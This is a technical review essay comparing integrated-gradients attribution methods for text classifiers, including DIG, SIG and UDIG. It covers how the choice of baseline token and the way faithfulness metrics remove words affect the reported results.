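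Sanyal and Ren take the success of random anchors as evidence that being near any real word helps, even an unrelated one. They may be right, but a random anchor may not keep the path near a word, because monotonizing can overwrite most of the anchor's coordinates. If the baseline is at zero and embedding coordinates scatter evenly around it, a random word has the right sign in half of its coordinates and a small enough size in half of those, so the first point takes only about a quarter of its coordinates from the word. The gain might instead come from the uneven steps, or from bending the path in almost any way. WAE for the random rules would help to decide between these explanations, but Sanyal and Ren don't report it. Running the same procedure with anchors made of random numbers would be even more informative. If those also beat IG, closeness to words could hardly be the reason for the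 gain.

### The human ranking

Sanyal and Ren also asked people to compare DIG, IG and GradientSHAP. They chose two of the nine settings, DistilBERT on SST2 and BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, and took 50 sentences of 5 to 25 words from each dataset. For each sentence, annotators saw the model's label and three copies of the text, one for each method, with stronger highlighting on words with larger attributions. They ranked the copies from 1 to 3, giving 1 to the copy that best justified the prediction. The study used the better DIG variant for each dataset, and DIG's average rank was significantly better than IG's ($p < 0.001$ on SST2 and $p < 0.0001$ on Rotten Tomatoes). Neither setting used RoBERTa, the model on which DIG did worst.

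Sanyal and Ren infer that people find DIG's explanations trustworthy. The result is good evidence that the explanations are plausible, meaning they look convincing. It is not evidence that they are faithful, because the annotators could see which words ought to matter but couldn't know which ones the model used. If a classifier had learned to call a review positive because of a full stop, a faithful explanation would highlight the full stop, and annotators would rank that explanation last.

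Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for this reason that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. Evidence that explanations help people work with a model doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would not show how it made its predictions.

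In practice, a method can score higher on one of the two properties and lower on the other. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to predictions on many altered copies of a text. Attention agreed better with the passages that human annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a scale up to 1), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that passages marked by people don't necessarily score well on sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

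Sanyal and Ren show ten sentences with highlights from both methods. They judge DIG's highlights more plausible in seven and IG's in three, but warn that such examples are only a sanity check.

### Removing words also creates unnatural inputs

DIG is meant to avoid inputs unlike anything the model saw in training, but the tests of DIG use such inputs. A review reads unnaturally with a fifth of its words deleted, and even more so with only a fifth left. The tests therefore fail the training requirement in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, as IG's path does.

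Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model's response to texts with replaced words depends partly on accidents, including the random numbers that set its initial weights, because training never taught it how to handle such texts. A more common version of this objection is that nobody can tell whether a prediction fell because information was missing or because the text was strange. Hase and colleagues think this version is too weak, since for any one trained model, replacing the words is plainly what changed the prediction.

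One example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with [MASK] leaves only [MASK], an input the model never saw in training, so any explanation that uses the model's output for it reflects something other than what the model learned. People who read a faithfulness score don't expect it to measure something the model didn't learn.

How much this matters depends on how one removes the words. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SST2 and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and then removed random words in five ways. Replacing the words with [MASK] and hiding them from the model's attention worked best. BERT lost up to 10.5 percentage points more accuracy on SST2 with zero vectors than with [MASK], and RoBERTa lost up to 4.7 points more with deletion than with hiding. Sanyal and Ren use zero padding for log-odds and deletion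 for the other two scores, so all three depend on relatively disruptive kinds of removal.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose showing the model such texts during training, by adding to every batch a copy of each example with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. With or without this training, LIME beat IG on both faithfulness scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, for all five datasets in their main comparison, but the training reduced its lead every time. On SNLI, its lead in sufficiency fell from 24 points to 6. DIG's largest lead over IG on either score is 14 points. The experiment didn't include DIG, and LIME has an advantage of its own because it works by removing words. But the results suggest that DIG's lead might shrink in the same way, even if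 the order of the methods stayed the same.

An older answer to the objection is to retrain the model on texts without the supposedly important words and measure how much worse it performs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, list three problems with this: it takes a lot of computation, it leaks the correct labels, and it tests a different model from the one in use. They instead fine-tune the model once, masking a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each batch. A statistical test then checks whether the masked texts are still unusual inputs for the model. They call an explanation faithful only if masking its top words hurts performance more than masking random words does. They tested nine attribution methods with RoBERTa on 16 datasets, and those that work by masking words were generally more faithful than gradient methods.

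Other solutions also have problems. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a finding from image models that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the correct class. The replacement can also favour particular methods. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the ranking of attribution methods for images depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. They also proved that, for a linear model, IG is among the best possible methods under their deletion score if the replacement is zero, while plain gradients are best if it is random noise. In a linear model every path gives the same attributions, so a zero replacement would favour DIG as much as IG. In a real classifier, it could favour one more than the other. Sanyal and Ren used padding both as the baseline and as the replacement for log-odds, so a test with another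 token would be informative. Enguehard later tried [MASK].

The scores can also be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised the comprehensiveness of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65 on a dataset of medical trials, without changing the model's accuracy. The method detects when words have been removed from a text and changes the model's behaviour only then. Nothing suggests that this affected the DIG tests, which used public classifiers, but it shows that a high score can come entirely from how a model treats text with words removed.

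Later papers have tried to fix the scores. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) rescales them by the model's response to an all-zero input, which makes comparisons between models fairer. Sanyal and Ren's scores lack this correction, so BERT's poor sufficiency, for example, may be due more to BERT than to the explanations. Soft versions of the scores avoid a fixed cutoff by keeping or removing each word at random, with a probability set by its attribution. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this favors methods whose attributions are high on average, because more words are kept. They adjust the attributions so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. They then used the corrected scores to test IG and other methods on Llama and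 Mistral. Their own gradient-based method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

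## Whether the path or the baseline token makes the difference

Sanyal and Ren ran all their tests with [PAD] as the baseline. Enguehard repeated the nine combinations of model and dataset from both [PAD] and [MASK], using 50 points for IG and 30 for DIG-Greedy. From [PAD], DIG had better log-odds than IG in eight of the nine settings and did better on 25 of the 27 scores. From [MASK], IG had better log-odds in all nine settings and did better on 26 of the 27 scores. It did worse only on sufficiency for BERT on SST2 (0.352 against DIG's 0.345). For DistilBERT on SST2, log-odds from [PAD] was -0.954 for IG and -1.222 for DIG, while from [MASK] it was -1.96 for IG and -1.69 for DIG.

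Enguehard prefers [MASK] to [PAD] because training doesn't shape the [PAD] embedding, which could therefore be close to some words and far from others. If it were close to "dull", IG would compare "good" with something like "dull" when it should compare it with nothing. [MASK] replaces many different words during training, so ideally its embedding is about equally close to all words. Enguehard doesn't measure these distances, and admits that using a trained token seems to go against the idea of an uninformative baseline.

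From the reversal, Enguehard concludes that the discreteness of the embedding space may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought.

### Did the test change along with the baseline?

Gradient×Input uses no baseline, so its scores should be the same in both runs. But its log-odds differ in all nine settings. For RoBERTa on SST2, for example, they are -0.318 in the [PAD] run and -0.199 in the [MASK] run. The most likely explanation is that the log-odds test replaced the top words with each run's baseline token, though Enguehard doesn't mention this.

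Comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't seem to have this problem. For Gradient×Input, both scores match between the runs in five of the nine settings: all three models on Rotten Tomatoes, plus DistilBERT and BERT on SST2. A different random sample of reviews could explain the small discrepancies for the three models on IMDB. The discrepancy for RoBERTa on SST2 remains unexplained.

So log-odds can't be compared between the two runs, although IG and DIG presumably faced the same test within each run. Averaging the other two scores over the five matching settings gives a cleaner comparison:

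| | Comprehensiveness from [PAD] | Comprehensiveness from [MASK] | Sufficiency from [PAD] | Sufficiency from [MASK] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.209 | 0.358 | 0.317 | 0.264 |
| DIG-Greedy | 0.256 | 0.292 | 0.304 | 0.279 |

With [PAD] as the baseline, replacing the straight path with a nonlinear one raises comprehensiveness by 0.047. Keeping the straight path and changing the baseline to [MASK] raises it by 0.149, about three times as much. With [MASK] as the baseline, switching to the nonlinear path makes both scores worse.

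This is strong evidence that a method can score well without staying near real words, because IG from [MASK] also takes nearly all its gradients at points between words. It doesn't quite show that closeness to words is irrelevant. The line to [MASK] might pass nearer to words than the line to [PAD] does, and Enguehard doesn't report the word-approximation error for either. DIG might also do badly from [MASK] because its sum can be numerically inaccurate in a way that adding points doesn't fix.

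### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard's second objection is that IG and DIG both move every word of the sentence at once, so the sentences along the way may mean something quite different from the original. DIG picks the anchors for each word separately, so even if every point on its path were a real word, the words together might not make a sensible sentence.

Enguehard's alternative, Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG), moves one word and leaves the rest alone. The baseline for word $i$, written $\bar{x}^i$, is the original sentence with only that word replaced by [MASK]. The score for coordinate $j$ of the word is

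$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha(x-\bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

SIG adds up the coordinates of each word and then rescales all the words' scores by a common factor, which doesn't affect their ranking. Before the rescaling, it satisfies a form of completeness for each word separately:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

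This equation has a consequence that Enguehard doesn't discuss. The right-hand side is the drop in the model's output when [MASK] replaces word $i$. We can compute it without gradients or a path, by running the model on the sentence with and without the mask and subtracting. Any path from [MASK] to the word, straight or bent, gives the same total if the sum is accurate. At the level of words, then, SIG uses extra computation to approximate leave-one-out, the simple method of removing each word in turn and measuring how the output changes.

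In Enguehard's tests, SIG has the best result on 23 of the 27 scores with [MASK] as the baseline and on all 27 with [PAD]. Its average comprehensiveness over the five matching settings hardly depends on the token (0.383 with [PAD] and 0.389 with [MASK]), perhaps because the rest of the sentence stays intact around the replaced word. But the tests suit SIG, because they score a ranking by removing words, and SIG in effect ranks words by the result of removing them.

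SIG is slow because it needs a separate path for every word. With 50 points per path, a 25-word sentence takes 1,250 gradient computations. On one graphics card, 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days with BERT. Enguehard recommends using fewer points for long texts. On SST2 with BERT, SIG with 10 points had a comprehensiveness of 0.373, against 0.352 for IG with 250 points, which takes about as much computation. Leave-one-out would need only 26 runs of the model for a 25-word sentence, but Enguehard's comparison doesn't include it.

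Moving words separately also loses information about how they jointly affect the output. Suppose a review contains "good" and "great", and either word is enough for a positive label, so that $F(a,b) = 1-(1-a)(1-b)$, where 0 stands for [MASK] and 1 for the real word. Masking one word leaves the output at 1, so SIG gives both words a score of 0, even though masking both would lower it to 0. IG gives each word 1/2. If the label requires both words, so that $F(a,b) = ab$, SIG gives each word 1, for a total of twice the actual change in output. IG again gives each word 1/2.

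So SIG's scores generally don't add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full sentence and an all-[MASK] sentence. For BERT on SST2, Enguehard measured a Delta of 4.82 for SIG and 0.304 for IG, in units of the model's output.

### Evenly spaced anchors

In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) kept DIG's idea of passing near real words but tried to fix its path, which can stray far from the straight line and have points that bunch together. Their method, UDIG, starts with evenly spaced points on IG's straight line. For each point, it finds the nearest vocabulary words, picks an anchor among them by the Greedy or MaxCount rule, and monotonizes the anchor as DIG does. Each anchor therefore stays near its own part of the line.

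Sinha Roy and Kundu tested UDIG with DistilBERT and BERT on the same three sentiment datasets. UDIG had the best log-odds and the best or equal best comprehensiveness in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the best sufficiency in four. But it started from [MASK], while DIG started from [PAD]. They don't state IG's baseline, but it was apparently [PAD] too, because IG's scores in three of the combinations are identical to those Sanyal and Ren published. The comparison therefore changes both the path and the token, and they don't report results for UDIG from [PAD].

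Enguehard's figures help to separate the two. In those three settings, the two papers' comprehensiveness scores for IG from [PAD] agree to within 0.003, which suggests that their tests are comparable. Here are the comprehensiveness scores for the other methods:

| Setting | DIG from [PAD] (Sinha Roy and Kundu) | UDIG from [MASK] (Sinha Roy and Kundu) | DIG from [MASK] (Enguehard) | IG from [MASK] (Enguehard) |
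|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 0.301 | 0.389 | 0.384 | 0.445 |
| SST2, BERT | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.287 | 0.345 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.245 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.341 |

When DIG also starts from [MASK], UDIG's advantage almost disappears, and plain IG from [MASK] beats both. IG also has better sufficiency than UDIG in two of the three settings. Comparing results across papers is risky because the code may differ, but these numbers suggest that UDIG's gains come mainly from the baseline token and little from the evenly spaced anchors.

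Sinha Roy and Kundu make their own argument for [MASK]: a baseline should bring the model's output close to zero. For a sequence of 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 with [MASK] and 0.80 with [PAD]. For a single token, though, the two outputs were about equally far from zero (1.36 and 1.40). They suggest that [PAD] does worse because training may have altered its embedding. That explanation can't be right for the same model as Enguehard's objection to [PAD], which is that training leaves its embedding unchanged.

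They also tried the methods on question answering, using 950 examples from SQuAD, a dataset in which the model has to find the answer to a question within a passage. The model predicts where the answer starts and ends, and each prediction gets its own attributions. The test masked the top half of the tokens, more than the usual 20%. For the start of the answer, the scores were:

| | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
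|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.732 | 0.472 |
| DIG | 0.724 | 0.523 |
| UDIG | 0.742 | 0.446 |

The methods ranked in the same order for the end of the answer. DIG did worse than IG on all four scores, so its advantage on sentiment may not carry over to other tasks. DIG's sentiment results were also less consistent here than in 2021. With BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, DIG did worse than IG on all three scores.

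DIG's numerical error was also much larger in these tests. Its median Delta on SST2 was 33% with DistilBERT and 44% with BERT, and on IMDB with BERT it reached 110%. Sanyal and Ren had reported an average of 4.9% for DistilBERT on SST2. Sinha Roy and Kundu don't explain the difference, which could come from the number of neighbours or another setting. UDIG's median Delta was lower than DIG's in every test but still ranged from 15% to 31%, far above the usual 5% target. The different baselines complicate this comparison too, because they change the total that the attributions should add up to.

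On the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, with 30 points per path, DIG took twice as long as IG and UDIG took six times as long as IG. With 10 points, UDIG took as long as DIG did with 30 and scored better on all three measures, though it again used a different baseline token.

### Other bends and other baselines

Random anchors gave DIG most of its gain over IG, so almost any bend in the path might help. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against this, using a method designed for images. The method treats the difference between input and baseline as a matrix, splits it into components, and introduces the largest first. A setting called the overlap controls the shape of the path, which becomes IG's straight line as the overlap approaches 1.

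On images, this path clearly beat IG. On text, Kim and colleagues scored each method by how quickly the prediction returned as they inserted the top-ranked features, minus how much of it remained as they deleted them. For DistilBERT on SST2, the path scored 0.214 at an overlap of 0.1 and 0.271 at 0.9, against 0.272 for IG. Strongly bent paths also did worse than IG for BERT-base on both SST2 and IMDB. The exception was BERT-large on IMDB, where the most bent path scored 0.175 and IG scored 0.162, but Gradient×Input beat both with 0.195. The bent path isn't designed to stay near words, so these results don't test DIG's central idea, but they do show that bending the path doesn't always improve on IG.

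[MASK] isn't always the better baseline either. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) studied a RoBERTa-based model that measures agency in a text, a focus on setting and achieving goals. They ran IG from four baselines: zeros, [MASK], [PAD] and the average of all the embeddings. The differences were small, but [MASK] was consistently the worst on comprehensiveness and sufficiency across four text collections. They chose zeros, which also brought the model's output closest to zero at most text lengths.

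It is unclear why this result differs from Enguehard's. RoBERTa alone can't explain the difference, since switching the baseline to [MASK] raised IG's comprehensiveness from 0.151 to 0.354 with RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes. The task and the scoring both differed. Aghababaei and colleagues ranked words by the absolute size of their attributions and counted changes in the output in either direction, whereas the usual scores count only a fall as a success. They also found little benefit from SIG, which they ran with a baseline of zeros. It beat IG only on comprehensiveness for texts of up to about ten tokens, and took ten times as long. They didn't test DIG because of the computation it requires and its inconsistent results with RoBERTa in 2021.

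The best baseline therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, so someone using IG on a new classifier would benefit from trying several.

### Models without a [MASK] token

Most text-generating models learn to predict the next token and have no [MASK] token. Enguehard suggests using [PAD] as the baseline instead, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest [PAD] or zeros. Neither is an ideal substitute, because IG did poorly with a [PAD] baseline on the sentiment classifiers, and Liu and colleagues found that a zero baseline produced misleading gradients in LLaMA-3.2.

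IG's one win in Liu and colleagues' benchmark also depended on how they removed tokens. On a translation task with the model Gemma-3 4B, IG scored best when the researchers replaced the top-ranked tokens with zeros, which were also IG's baseline. When they used a padding token instead, IG tied for last among the five attribution methods. Picard and colleagues found a similar dependence with images.

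In LLaMA-3.2, the misleading gradients were the ones close to the baseline, and DIG could suffer more from them than IG does. In tint, DIG multiplies the gradient at the baseline itself by the first step away from it. With 30 points, that step can cover about 39% of the whole distance in coordinates that no anchor fits, whereas IG with 20 points gives each point only 5% of the weight. DIG did beat IG from [PAD] on classifiers, and Inseq offers both DIG and SIG for text-generating models, but only a test on generative models would show whether DIG helps there.

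One alternative is to do without a baseline. Liu and colleagues' Jacobian Scopes measure how strongly a tiny change to each token in the real text could shift the model's prediction. This takes one gradient computation, compared with 20 for their version of IG. The best of their three variants significantly beat the better of IG and Gradient×Input in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On passages whose last word LLaMA-3.2 3B had to predict, the best variants scored -1.17, IG scored -0.69 and random deletion scored -0.23, where lower is better. However, like any gradient at a single point, Jacobian Scopes can miss a word whose effect has levelled off. Leave-one-out is another option, but it needs a replacement token and one model run for every token in the prompt.

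Another option is to train a model that has a suitable baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which is trained to restore texts in which [MASK] replaces a random share of the tokens, from none to all. The paper applies ordinary straight-line IG to this model, with [MASK] as the baseline. The model has learned to treat [MASK] as missing information, so even a text made entirely of [MASK] is a familiar input. BERT's training, by contrast, masks only about 15% of the tokens.

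During training, each position in Steerling-8B's input holds either a real token or [MASK], never a blend of the two. The model was therefore trained only on the two ends of the line, although the paper also describes the points between them as states on which it was trained. Sanyal and Ren's original concern about points between word embeddings applies to Steerling-8B as well.
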